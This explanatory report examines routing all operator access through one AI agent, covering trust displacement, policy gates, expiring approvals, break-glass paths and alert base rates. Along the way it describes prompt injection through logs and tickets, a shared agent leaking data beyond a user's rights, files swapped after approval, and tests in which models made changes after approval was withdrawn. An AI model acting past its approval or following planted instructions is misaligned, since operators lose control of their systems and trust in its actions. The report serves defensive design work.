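# Routing Operator Access Through One AI Interface: Concentrated Risk and Emergency Fallback

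## Operator access and the proposal to put one AI in front of it

Operator access is the power to inspect and change computer systems while they are in use. An *operator* is a person whose job requires that power, such as a system administrator or a site reliability engineer (an engineer who keeps large online services running). Their *target systems* are the servers, databases, network devices and services they administer. Operators usually reach these systems by many separate routes, which organisations add one at a time as they buy new equipment and software. One proposal would replace those routes with a single AI agent, a language model connected to software that can take actions. The agent would receive requests in ordinary language and arrange the work.

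Routing all operator access through one AI agent gives defenders fewer entry points to guard and monitor, but a failure there does more damage. An attacker who gains control of the agent may reach every system behind it, and an outage can lock out the people who would repair it. A workable design therefore needs an emergency access path that does not depend on the AI, though that path creates security risks of its own.

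### The usual ways in

An *access path* is one distinct way of reaching a target system with administrative power. Five kinds cover most of what operators use.

| Access path | What people do with it | Credential | Where the rules sit | Where the record goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote shell | Type commands directly on a server | A key or password for an account on that machine | The server's user and file permissions | The server's login records, plus a session recording if someone set one up |
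| Cloud console | Start, stop and reconfigure rented machines through the provider's website | A company login, usually with a second factor | Roles and policies in the provider's permission system | The provider's audit log |
| Database client | Read and alter tables | A database username and password | Grants inside the database | The query log, which busy sites often leave partly off |
| Deployment tool | Put new software or settings on many servers at once | A login or token for the tool | Approval rules in the tool | The deployment history |
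| Vendor support account | Let a supplier's engineers diagnose their own product | An account for the supplier's staff, sometimes a shared one | The contract, and whatever limits the product offers | The product's log and the supplier's ticket system |

Every path has its own credentials, rules and logs because each program checks permission for itself, in terms of the objects it handles. A remote shell handles files and processes, a database handles tables and rows, and a cloud console handles machines and networks. To enforce a simple rule such as "nobody copies customer records out of the company", someone has to write it separately as file permissions, database grants and a cloud policy, and a gap in any of them defeats the rule. Similarly, an investigator who wants to know what one operator did on a given night has to match up several logs, which may use different names for the same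 person.

Narrow permissions take work to set up and more work to adjust, so organisations tend to give operators broad ones and leave them in place. Permission that a person holds even when they are not using it is called *standing access*. It lets an operator respond at three in the morning without waiting for permission, but it also lets a thief with the operator's password get in without waiting.

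### Watching, advising and acting

An AI can have very different roles in operator access. One is only to monitor the commands employees write, as Buck Shlegeris (2024) sketched in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*. Each command first goes, with its context, to an AI that judges how suspicious it looks. The AI blocks a very suspicious command and alerts one of the employee's colleagues. It lets a mildly suspicious command run and marks it for later review. Employees keep their credentials and continue to write their own commands.

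The AI may also advise operators. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, an AI service for looking after applications in Microsoft's cloud, has a read-only mode in which it inspects applications, reports on them and suggests what to do. The operator decides whether to act on a suggestion and makes any change through the same paths as before.

The agent may also make changes itself. In the product's review mode, it might find that a web application is slow because it is short of memory, propose a restart, warn of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and wait for a person to press Approve. In autonomous mode, it restarts the application and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends review mode for incidents in production, and suggests that customers watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before letting it handle any pattern alone. Human approval matters a good deal for safety, but the agent's software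 carries out the change in either mode.

The positions differ most in what happens when the AI fails. A faulty AI that screens commands lets bad ones through, or blocks good ones until somebody switches it off. If an AI that only advises stops responding, operators lose some time. An AI that acts can do damage directly, and if operators have given up their own access, they can't work when it is unavailable.

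### Trust displacement

Shlegeris proposed *trust displacement*, a more drastic idea than monitoring. Some tasks require people to hold powers that they could also use to cause a security failure. He suggested giving such tasks to an AI, taking the powers away from the people, and letting them ask the AI when they need the tasks done. In his example of system administration, employees would ordinarily lose the ability to type shell commands and would send requests to a system-administrator AI instead.

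He was writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, with AI companies in mind. Their main fear is theft of a trained model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). He focused on insiders because he reasoned that most outside attackers first gain the ability to impersonate one.

The argument for displacement over monitoring is that commands are exact, and a careful insider can write one whose harmful effect a monitor overlooks. For example, an operator allowed to archive a web server's logs could write the command with a file pattern that seems to match only logs but also matches a file of passwords. If the operator can only write "archive last week's logs from the web server", the AI chooses the pattern, so the operator can't use it to slip in the password file. Shlegeris hopes that an attacker would find it hard to persuade the model to write something with harmful consequences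 that the model does not foresee.

The hope concerns commands and does not cover every bad request. A dishonest operator can still ask, in plain English, for a change that looks routine but creates a way into the system. Plain language also lets an attacker argue with the model, and Shlegeris himself regards jailbreaks, inputs that make a model abandon its restrictions, as a crucial problem.

He says he is assuming an AI that does not deliberately work against its owner. If the model might do so, he thinks a company would need further measures, mostly sting operations, but he expects most of the argument to hold. He wrote in the Redwood Research post that he was "very unsure" whether his techniques would radically reduce computer security risk overall. He was more hopeful that a powerful AI with a very good understanding of a company's networks would make it possible to drastically cut the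 risk of insiders stealing large amounts of data. He left open whether the models of 2024 were good enough to try any of this.

One reply to *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* connected trust displacement with an older practice, the tool proxy, a program that offers operators a set of high-level actions so that they do not need low-level access. Defining those actions is slow work for engineers who know the system well, so companies do it only for especially sensitive or dangerous operations. An AI that built the actions, or performed them on request, would reduce that work. The same reader doubted that employees would accept the change unless the AI route was faster or easier than the old one. Another reader objected that security mechanisms become more of a threat themselves as companies give them more power, and that extra safeguards have a record of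 locking out the people they protect. A third expected the models of the time to break things constantly, even without an attacker. This last objection has held up least well, since companies now let agents change live systems, but the objection about powerful security mechanisms is as strong as it was then.

### What companies have built since

In 2024 trust displacement was a proposal, and Shlegeris noted that AI companies had no plans to adopt such measures. Partial versions have since appeared. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, took its DevOps Agent, since renamed Ops Agent, from advising to acting in under nine months. AWS opened the agent to public preview on 2 December 2025, and that month it told customers to grant the agent read-only permissions. On 25 August 2026, according to AWS's *Document history*, the company added guidance on "directed actions", operations that an operator asks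 the agent to take on connected services and accounts.

Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the feature within days on two demonstration faults. The agent repaired a faulty network route after Takayama pressed Approve. It could not restore a missing firewall rule in front of a database because AWS had not included that operation in its supported actions. The agent also will not delete resources, whatever permissions the customer grants and whoever approves, and AWS expects operators to delete them using their own credentials. This precaution is sensible, but it relies on operators still having credentials, so the product is far from trust displacement.

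Other companies have adopted AI to a similar extent. At Meta (2026), users open a session in a browser or terminal and direct agents with typed text, and the agents reach infrastructure through code changes, configuration, command-line tools and remote calls. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports that a Google agent handles minor incidents without approval, while the company's reliability engineers still manage production mainly from the command line. Commercial products now do part of what Shlegeris proposed, which is to give the work to an AI. His proposal also removes people's own access, which creates the dependence on the AI, but this is much harder to find in these companies' accounts.

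### An example company and its vocabulary

A hypothetical company has 40 operators and 12 target systems, each with 3 access paths, for a total of 36 paths. The three paths to a database are a remote shell on its host machine, the cloud console and a database client. The three paths to a network device are a remote shell, a web console and a vendor support account. The company decides to close all 36 paths and replace them with one AI interface and one emergency path.

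*The interface* is the single AI agent and its surrounding software, and all routine operator access passes through it. The language model inside proposes actions but cannot perform them. Its proposals go to a *policy gate*, ordinary rule-based software that allows each action, refuses it or escalates it to a person. In December 2026, AWS announced Greenlight, a service with a similar purpose. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* reports that Greenlight enforces its rules outside the environment where an agent runs, so the agent cannot get round them. Approved actions go to the *executor*, the component that can act on the 12 target systems. When the 36 paths are closed, these systems stop accepting the operators' own logins and accept the executor's instead.

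The interface is now a *single point of failure*, a component whose failure alone stops or compromises the whole system. Before the change, someone who stole the login for one database client could ruin one database, but someone who takes over the interface may be able to ruin all 12 systems. The amount of damage one error or compromise can do is called its *blast radius*. Ordinary tools can also have a very large blast radius. Meta gives the example of command-line tools that run the same command on millions of servers, which it may bar its agents from using.

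An attacker can also misuse the interface without stealing a password. *Prompt injection* is text that an attacker plants in material an AI reads, such as a log entry or support ticket, to make the AI follow the attacker's instructions. A *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Shared agents can make the same mistake without being tricked. In an example The Hacker News published from a security vendor that sells a product to address this problem, a new marketing employee with deliberately narrow permissions asks the company's agent to analyse customer losses and receives detailed customer data that he could not have opened himself.

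The 40 operators need an *emergency path*, a break-glass route to the target systems for use only when the interface is down or the company has reason to distrust it. An *emergency stop* halts the AI's actions but does not by itself give anyone access, so a company that has only a stop can end up with an idle AI and 12 systems that nobody can repair. In *AI in SRE*, a shorter companion to the Google paper, Google engineers Malesevic and Heiser include well-defined backup options and continuity plans for AI failure among their principles for such agents.

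A backup can fail along with the system it backs up. In a *circular dependency*, a repair tool needs the broken system to work, as when emergency logins travel over the network that operators are trying to repair. In a *common-cause failure*, one event disables several supposedly independent components together, such as the expiry of a security certificate that both the interface and the emergency path rely on. Attackers may also target the emergency path, and employees in a hurry may use it to bypass the interface. *Two-person activation*, which opens the path only when two authorised people act, is meant to reduce these two risks.

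### The question

Whether replacing 36 access paths with one interface reduces total risk depends on how much less likely a compromise becomes, how well the policy gate and executor contain the damage if one happens, and whether the emergency path works when the interface fails. The 36 paths give an attacker 36 places to try, but a break-in through one may stay small, and an outage of one often leaves two other ways to reach the same system. The interface puts everything behind a single entry point, which is watched much more closely.

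The old arrangement may also be weaker than its 36 separate paths suggest. If all 40 operators sign in to most of the paths with the same company account, one stolen account or one outage of the login service can already affect many paths at once. The interface then has to improve on that arrangement, which is easier than improving on 36 independent paths.

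## What happens to a request inside the interface

The damage an attacker can do by capturing one part of the interface depends on which part holds the authority to act, so the attacker does not necessarily gain access to all 12 target systems. Suppose Priya, a database administrator at the example company, types "restart the payments database replica". (A replica is a live copy of a database that answers read queries to reduce the load on the main copy.) A language model, a policy gate, perhaps a second person and an executor all handle her request before the replica restarts. The company can give each of them a great deal of authority or almost none.

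### The version without AI

Google built most of the functions this interface needs into *safe proxies*, programs without AI that sit between its engineers and its live systems. The proxy checks each engineer's command against a policy before passing it on. Engineers can't bypass the proxy, because Google configures each target system to accept calls only from it and lists which roles may make which calls.

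Google's Tool Proxy is a single program that runs command-line tools on engineers' behalf. Some of these tools can turn off a server, and one wrong selector can stop several services at once. Google wrote the proxy because building logging and approval into every tool would have been difficult and expensive. In a sample policy that Google published, members of an administrators' group may run the tool for Borg, Google's cluster manager, with any parameters if a member of a group of leads approves. The engineer types the usual command with the proxy's name and address in front. The proxy logs the call, checks the engineer's group, waits for a lead to approve, runs the command and returns the output.

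*Zero Touch Prod*, by the Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), describes how approval can run through a separate service. The proxy asks this service for approval and waits while it notifies the people who may give it. The log then records who acted, when, what they did and why. The paper also describes safety checks that depend on the state of production. For instance, software can refuse to stop a service that still has user traffic, no matter who asks. Google estimates that the whole Zero Touch Prod programme could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages the company evaluated.

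Google lets engineers list resource use without approval, but a second person must approve commands that delete data or shut a service down (Google, 2024). For sufficiently sensitive services, the requester must also cite an ongoing production emergency. Someone who steals one engineer's account can therefore run only the safe commands without involving another person.

Priya gives the interface a sentence, not the exact command that someone using a proxy would need to know how to write, so a language model has to produce the command. The model can misread her request or follow an attacker's instructions. Once the command is written, the remaining steps can still be handled by ordinary software of the kind Google already had.

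### From a sentence to a log entry

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who holds authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authenticate | Priya's login and second factor | Signed proof of her identity, valid for a short time | The company's login service |
| Interpret | Her sentence | A structured request: restart, production, payments replica 2 | Priya, who confirms what she meant |
| Plan | The structured request and readings from the systems | A list of proposed actions | Nobody: the model can only propose |
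| Check | The proposed actions, Priya's identity, the current state of the systems | Allow, refuse or escalate, for each action | The staff who write the policy, through the gate |
| Approve | The exact action and its predicted effect | An approval that expires, or a refusal | A second authorised person |
| Execute | The approved action and the proof of Priya's identity | The command's result | The executor, within Priya's rights |
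| Verify | Fresh readings from the replica | Success, or a failure that needs a new plan | Nobody: this step only reads |
| Log | An entry from every step | A history that neither Priya nor the model can edit | The staff who own the log |

Requests can be ambiguous. If the company has two payments replicas in production and one for testing, Priya's sentence fits all three, and the model should ask which one she means. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, propose that software should then issue an *intent certificate*, a short-lived record of what the request covers. It names the requester, the kinds of action, the resources and an expiry time. It can remove permissions for the duration of the request but can't add any. The certificate is based only on the user's own message, so if the model later reads a log entry containing the planted words "export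 the customer table", the certificate still doesn't cover an export.

The certificate can only be as accurate as the interpretation of Priya's sentence. A sensible plan would move read traffic off replica 2, restart the replica, wait until it has caught up with the main copy, and move the traffic back. Priya mentioned only the restart, but a certificate that covers only the restart blocks the rest of the plan. One that covers "anything needed for the payments database" hardly restricts the model. Zhu and Wang found the same problem in their tests and call certificate precision the main remaining bottleneck.

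The gate works best on structured proposals. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), the planner can choose an operation from a fixed list and fill in full paths and typed arguments. The gate then doesn't have to interpret shell text, where an attacker can write the same deletion in dozens of ways. For Priya's restart, the gate would check that she may restart payments replicas, that replica 1 is healthy, and that nobody else is already restarting something in the same group.

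If the gate escalates a request, a colleague sees the named replica, the traffic it carries and the predicted downtime. The request should lapse if nobody answers. Jing's gate treats no answer as a refusal, so a forgotten request can't take effect the next morning.

A command that finishes without an error may still have failed. The replica may be running but hours behind the main copy, so the interface has to read the replica's state again before it restores traffic. If the restart did not work, the model can propose another action, but that proposal also has to go through the gate because Priya's colleague approved only one restart.

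Each component should write its log entry when it acts, so that a crash partway through a request still leaves a record. But when Jing had two processes writing to the log at once, the log silently lost 9.66% of its records, and with eight it lost 31.32%. A file lock stopped the losses but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. An interface that serves 40 operators will often have several requests in progress, so it would need such a fix from the start.

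### Google's AI Operator

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a similar sequence now in use at Google, in which an agent called AI Operator starts from a production alert instead of an engineer's request. The agent investigates the alert, identifies a likely cause and chooses a remedy, such as moving traffic away from a group of machines. It can't carry out the remedy itself, so it sends a proposal to a separate actuation layer, Actus, which fills in the parameters and turns the proposal into an execution plan.

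Actus must then do a dry run, which predicts the effect of an action without changing anything. Google requires every system that agents may use to support dry runs. Actus also checks that the action addresses an open incident and does not conflict with another action in progress. After the change, Actus polls the infrastructure to see whether the change worked. AI Operator also waits for a set period and investigates again if the alert has not cleared.

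Google grades its automation on five levels. At L0 people do everything, and at L1 software monitors and investigates. At L2 the software also makes the change, but only after a person approves. At L3 it approves and acts by itself in specific, well-defined situations, and at L4 it would manage a whole incident through several steps. AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for the minor incidents it may mitigate alone. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not define "minor", but they say the aim is to automate routine, predictable incidents, such as local capacity shortages and known faults that pass quickly. By that standard, AI Operator might restart a test replica alone but would probably need an engineer's approval to restart a production payments replica.

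An agent gains L3 for a kind of incident by matching remedies that human experts have verified. An answer of "roll back" scores nothing unless it names the exact program and version. Even with L3, if Actus finds a high risk score or an abnormal state in production, it downgrades the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer. This seems right for a single request, but in a large outage many requests could be downgraded at once and reach engineers who are already busy. Engineers can also halt agent actions with a "Red Button".

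Google gives each agent its own identity, separate from any person's, and grants it permissions on demand. This lets Google's systems reserve some actions for people and attribute every automated change to a particular agent. The company reports that AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents but gives no error rate for the agent's remedies, so outsiders cannot tell how well the L3 boundary has held.

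### Whose rights the executor uses

The simplest way to build the interface is to give the AI an administrator account on all 12 systems. In a hypothetical example, Priya asks for a restart of payments replica 2 at 02:10. At 02:11 Tom, a network engineer with no rights on any database, asks the agent to clear whatever is slowing the payments service, and the agent restarts replica 1. Both replicas are now down. The database's log records both restarts under the account "ops-agent", without Priya's or Tom's name.

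The interface may have kept its own record of who asked for what, but investigators would then be relying on the component they are investigating, and the database holds nothing they could check it against. If the record is missing, they have to match restarts to requests by time, which is guesswork when requests overlap. The shared account also let Tom go beyond his own permissions, as the marketing employee did with his company's agent.

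Alternatively, the AI only proposes actions, and the executor carries them out with the requester's own rights. The executor forwards proof of Priya's identity with the call. The database accepts the connection because it comes from the executor, and allows the restart because Priya is allowed to restart replicas. It refuses Tom's request. The database records Priya's name, the interface and the request in its log. Google relies on identity forwarding to limit what an attacker gains by taking over a safe proxy, since no request runs under the proxy's own role.

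Forwarding a name alone would not give much protection. If the database accepts any name the executor sends, an attacker who captures the executor can send Priya's. The database needs proof that the executor can't produce itself, such as a short-lived token that the login service signs. An attacker could still misuse the tokens passing through a captured executor, but only to do what the operators with open requests are allowed to do. That is much less than access to 12 systems at any hour, unless those operators have very broad rights.

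Many operators do have such rights, and the AI then has the same rights when it handles their requests. Google reduces this problem by making engineers eligible for a powerful role without putting them in it. When they need the role, they request temporary membership, which requires a reason and another person's approval and usually lasts less than a day.

The agent needs an identity too. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a boundary outside the model that keeps the target's credential out of the agent's reach. The platform attaches the agent's identity to each call in a place the agent cannot write to, because an agent that could choose its own identity could pick a looser policy. The data owner sets the most that any agent may do, and the policy for a particular agent can only reduce it. For Priya's request, this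 would limit the action to what both she and the agent may do. When no operator has made a request, as with AI Operator's alerts, only the agent's identity is available, and it should carry narrow rights.

### Why an approval must name one action and expire

Priya's colleague approves a restart of replica 2 because replica 1 is healthy. Four minutes later, before the executor acts, replica 1 fails. The command and the approval haven't changed, but the restart would now leave the payments service with no working replica. An approval can also become outdated because the name "replica 2" now refers to a different machine, somebody has rewritten the script that performs the restart, or the colleague has changed their mind.

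Such failures have occurred in products on the market. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a single-author preprint, collects 17 security advisories for three agent products, all describing flaws that have been fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running an approved command on another machine or with arguments that the approval screen left out. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern a single product, OpenClaw, so they illustrate how approvals fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

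Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to check authority at the moment the change takes effect. The approval must still be live, name the exact operation, target and contents, and rest on facts that remain true. A single approval must meet all these conditions. Suppose Priya's colleague approves a restart under version 7 of the database's configuration. The configuration moves to version 8, and another colleague approves a restart under that version but then withdraws the approval. If software checks separately whether a live approval exists and whether someone has approved a restart under version 8, both checks pass, even though no live approval covers a restart under version 8.

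If approvals and databases are in separate systems, the approval service can issue a reservation, which is a single-use permit for one exact action with an expiry time. The database uses up the permit in the same transaction as the change. In tests on a desktop and on cloud machines, the checking software added less than a millisecond on average to a process of about 50 milliseconds. A reservation stays usable until it expires, even if the approver withdraws approval, so it has to expire quickly. When 16 workers tried to change one record at the same time, only one succeeded, because its change made the other 15 permits stale. Several operators working on one database during an incident would have the same problem and need fresh approvals.

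A good model can't replace this check. Santos-Grueiro instructed five models to make a change only while its approval held, then withdrew the approval or altered a fact behind it partway through. Without notice, four of the models made the change without authority in 25 to 34 of 36 runs. The fifth, Claude Fable 5, did so in 17 of the 22 runs that its provider did not block. A prompt notice cut the number of unauthorised changes to one for GPT-5.6 Sol and to zero for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Fable, but two smaller models still made 10 and 15. Even an obedient model can't prevent an unauthorised change if the approver withdraws approval after the model last checks it.

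The human approval step in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, leaves this gap open. It shows the reviewer the state at the time of the model's request and does not check again before acting. In 23 runs where the facts changed between the request and the action, all 28 writes went through without authority. In matched runs, a check at the moment of writing stopped all 28.

Jing made the same mistake while building a defence against it. An early version of the gate checked the description of an approved action but not the file that would run. In two of seven attempts, the attack swapped the file after approval and deleted a decoy. Once the approval covered the exact bytes, none of the seven ran. Across 31 attacks on the approval process, the share the system blocked rose from 61.3% to 90.3%. Another version let an agent reuse an old approval, so Jing made each approval work only once.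 Tests that ran the attacks exposed both faults, which reading through the design had not revealed.

### How much separation stops, and what it costs

Jing provides the most direct test of separating the planner, gate, executor and auditor. Jing is an independent researcher, and the paper has been submitted to the IEEE but not yet reviewed. The benchmark has 313 cases, from ordinary file work to broken policy files. When the agent acted directly, 98.3% of 117 disguised attacks succeeded. A gate that matched command text cut this to 43.6%, and using all four roles cut it to 30.8%. Adding an operating-system sandbox, which restricts where a program can write regardless of what the gate allowed, lowered it to 7.7%.

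The executor therefore needs a sandbox around it as well as a gate in front of it. The sandbox also caused the main inconvenience. The gate alone refused none of the 54 ordinary tasks, but with the sandbox added, the system refused 6 of them (11.1%) because the sandbox allowed writing in fewer places than the gate did.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing then ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that properly tested it, 5 (7.6%) had an effect. The match between the two rates is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate, because it did not predict that any of those five attacks would succeed. One of them deleted a file outside the permitted area, since the sandbox blocked such deletions only on its own disk volume.

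Jing also tested three current models without a gate, instructing them to seek approval before doing anything dangerous, and 94.7% of the disguised attacks still got through. Jing counts a model's request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would approve its own request. Fewer attacks should get through at a company where a colleague actually answers. By the same count, the full system still wrongly allowed 23.0% of plainly dangerous operations.

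Millstone and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 3,621 trials on simulated versions of the ticketing products Jira and ServiceNow. All four authors, however, work for Redpanda Data, and they based their prototype on the company's production system. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, if the answer contained an exact protected value, or if a forbidden change went through. Agents with written rules alone failed in 57.6% of trials, while agents with both the rules and the boundary failed in 0.2%. When each scenario is given equal weight, the improvement is smaller but still very large, at 41.2 percentage points.

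Most of that improvement concerns what the model gets to read. Forbidden changes, which matter more for a restart, were already rare and fell from 5.5% to zero. Task completion also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of that drop is intentional, because 12 of the 71 tasks involved something the policy was meant to refuse or hold. But even when the boundary only trimmed the request or the reply, agents completed just 71.7% of the work. The trials did not cover what happens after a person approves a held request, so they provide little evidence about the step where Priya's colleague comes in.

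Approval matters more in Zhu and Wang's results. In 306 trials with real models, their system completed no unsafe action, but it accepted unsafe proposals as drafts for later review at rates between 9% and 27%. The change that removed these drafts also made the system considerably less useful. For operators, such a draft means that a colleague has to notice what is wrong with a plausible request in their queue, perhaps in the middle of the night.

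## What consolidation saves in entry points and monitoring

The policy gate and the approval step check only requests that pass through the interface. Anyone who can still log in directly to a target system bypasses both. The savings therefore depend on how thoroughly the company closes the old access paths.

### Counting the entry points

The US standards institute NIST defines a system's *attack surface* as the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, change something or take data out. The example company starts with 36 such points, counting only access paths. After consolidation it has one interface, one emergency path and 12 rules, one on each target system, that refuse direct connections. The rules aren't entry points, but a failed rule opens one, so the company now has 14 things to secure instead of 36.

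This count makes the interface look better than it is, because it weights all entry points equally. A database client is a fairly simple program, while the interface contains a language model, a gate and an executor, any of which may have flaws. The model is also exposed to prompt injection, so a customer who had no way to send anything through the old database client may now be able to influence what the model proposes by filing a ticket.

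The result also depends on how attack surface is defined, and a review of the definitions lists several competing ones. One counts technical openings such as network sockets, and by that measure the company's surface shrinks a great deal. Another counts the actions that users can see and the resources each action changes. Under this definition, the surface doesn't shrink if the interface can do everything the 36 paths could. To reduce it, the company has to offer fewer or safer actions.

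### One forgotten path

Suppose the company closes 35 of its 36 paths but forgets a vendor support account on a network device. An attacker with that account's password has the same power over the device as before, with no gate or second person to stop them. The account may even be more dangerous than before, because staff who no longer use it won't change the password or notice a strange login. The attacker may also be able to use the device to redirect traffic between other systems.

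The forgotten account also makes the new log misleading. When records were scattered, investigators knew that any one of them was incomplete. Now an investigator who finds no entry for the device in the interface's log may conclude that nobody touched it, which is a sound conclusion only if there is no other way to reach the device.

Since the 1970s, security engineers have used the term *complete mediation* for the principle that a system should check that every access to every object is authorized, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal use. Forgotten access paths are often those used outside normal operation. For example, a technician may be able to plug a laptop into a device's console port, or backup software may hold an administrator account that nobody thinks of as a login.

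The 12 rules should therefore allow only the executor and the emergency path to connect to each target system. A rule that only blocks the three known paths would leave open a fourth that nobody remembered. Even a strict rule on incoming connections does not cover the console port or support software that opens an outgoing connection to its vendor. After the closure, the company should try every old login to confirm that it fails, and it should look for new paths whenever it installs equipment.

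A company that builds its own machines can remove the login. AWS states that nobody can log in to the host machines of its Nitro System, which run customers' virtual machines. Even staff with the highest privileges can do maintenance only through a limited set of administrative functions, which check permission and log each use. None of these functions reveals customer data. AWS says the usual commercial software for running virtual machines gives administrators full access. These are the company's own descriptions of its product. The example company buys its network devices from suppliers, so it will mostly have to block logins that it can't remove.

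### Narrow and broad administrative interfaces

A remote shell gives an operator access to nearly everything the operating system can do, but the operator usually needs very little of it. In the chapter *Design for Least Privilege*, Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues observe that people who manage production machines mostly install packages, change configuration files and restart programs. They recommend replacing the shell with small functions that each do one of these jobs, so that a company can grant an operator only the restart function, for example.

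Small functions are also much easier to audit. A log entry showing that an operator opened a shell session does not show what the operator did there. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily bypass many tools that record typed commands. Even a complete recording can be hard to read, because some programs redraw the whole screen, so an auditor has to replay the session, and because a single connection can carry several sessions at once. A function for changing configuration can instead log the operator's name and a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact file, which an auditor can check against the approved version.

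The company can get this benefit and still keep the shell's connection software. SSH, the standard protocol for remote logins, can also connect a user to a program that accepts only a few commands. Barrett and colleagues give the example of git-shell, which keeps SSH's identity checks and logging without exposing the rest of the operating system.

Barrett and colleagues advise designers to avoid open-ended interactive interfaces, which seems to count against an AI interface that accepts any English sentence. A shell has a fixed grammar and interprets a command the same way each time, whereas a language model may turn the same sentence into different proposals on different days.

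Whatever Priya types, the model can be limited to a fixed list of operations, as in Jing's design. Clever wording can change which operation it picks but cannot add one to the list. Google already works this way in part. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a command-line assistant that lets engineers investigate incidents in ordinary language. When an engineer uses it to start a mitigation, such as moving traffic, the action has to pass a central safety service. The checks on such actions are deterministic and apply equally to people and agents.

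This answers the objection better when the agent makes changes than when it reads. An agent that diagnoses faults needs to read widely, and anything it reads can end up in its reply. The gate therefore also has to limit what the model reads. Most of the effect of Millstone and colleagues' boundary came from that limit.

The gate may also grow broader over time. Operators will need actions that the list lacks, as Takayama did when AWS's agent could not restore a firewall rule. The quickest fix is to add a "run a shell command" operation, but that makes the interface as broad as the shells it replaced. Barrett and colleagues suggest treating repeated emergency access for the same task as a sign that the normal interface needs a new, safer function. Adding these functions takes steady engineering work. If each of the 12 systems needed 15 operations, for example, the company would have 180 to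 write, test and maintain.

### One log and one set of rules

With the interface, an investigator can find out who changed the payments database on a given night by running one search instead of matching up separate logs. The search returns each operator's name, the request, the action and the approval.

AWS describes a similar standard for its own staff. It logs administrative operations centrally, can trace every action to the person who performed it, and allows no shared team accounts, because they would hide who acted. It also monitors access for unusual activity in real time.

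The reason for an action is most useful when software can check it. At Google, staff can attach a structured reason to a logged event, such as a bug, ticket or customer case number. If a support worker opens a customer's payment details and cites a case, software can confirm that the details belong to the customer who opened the case. Barrett and colleagues say that free text would be much harder to check automatically, and that structured reasons have been key to expanding Google's audits.

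The model in an AI interface can find the right ticket and fill in its number, which saves Priya a step at a bad moment, but it can also write a plausible reason for almost anything. The gate should confirm that the ticket exists, is still open and concerns the payments database, and the log should keep Priya's own words separate from the model's summary.

Rules benefit similarly. The company can write "nobody copies customer records out of the company" once, in the gate, though someone still has to specify which operations on each system count as copying. Central rules can also cover products that the company cannot modify. Google uses its proxies to add controls to closed-source systems from other suppliers and to make changes such as restarts take effect gradually. But a mistake in a central rule affects every system it covers. Google lists policy configuration as a source of errors and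 gives teams templates with secure defaults. Its published sample policy includes a test that a certain command is allowed. The example company should also test that the gate refuses the commands it should refuse.

### Why most alerts would still be false

A complete log does not show which actions are malicious. As an illustration, suppose each of the 40 operators takes 100 actions a day, which makes 1,000,000 actions in a year of 250 working days. Suppose also that ten of those actions are malicious and that a detector catches 99% of malicious actions.

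At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless actions. The 9.9 real alerts therefore make up about 1% of all alerts (9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000)).

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in a year | Real alerts in a year | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | about 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.9 | about 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.9 | about 50% |

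The detector in the first row classifies 99.9% of harmless actions correctly, but 99 of every 100 alerts are still false because there are about 100,000 harmless actions for each malicious one. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change the share of alerts that are real, while cutting false alarms by a factor of ten would raise it about ninefold.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument for a small computer installation. Axelsson assumed 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector missed nothing. For two thirds of alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.001%. Axelsson believed that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms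 would soon learn to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate.

One person at the example company could review a thousand false alarms a year, which is four each working day. But a real alert would appear only about once every five weeks, and it would probably look much like the others. At larger companies the volume alone is too much, because flagging 0.1% of ten million daily events produces 10,000 alerts a day.

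Moving the same actions into one log doesn't change any of these numbers. Consolidation improves the alerts only if the detector can use the extra context to recognise harmless actions. For example, a database log may show Priya copying a large table at two in the morning, which looks like theft. If the detector also has access to an approved ticket for moving that table to a new server tonight, it can reasonably skip the alert. An attacker who knows this will try to get a ticket first, so the detector should not treat a ticket as proof that the copying is harmless.

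*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that Google has used since 2018 to identify insider threats from the context of each access. When an employee opens a document, database table or internal service, the detector compares the employee's working connections, such as shared meetings and code reviews, with those of the people who usually use that resource. A poor match raises the access's suspicion score. Google had few real attacks to learn from, so the researchers trained the detector to distinguish real accesses from artificial ones, made by pairing one employee's access with another employee's background.

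Facade also compares employees with each other. If several people in similar jobs use similar resources at about the same time, it discounts the event, since they probably share a business reason. This filter cut false alarms more than twentyfold among the rarest, highest-scoring requests to internal services, nearly halved them for database tables, and made no noticeable difference for documents.

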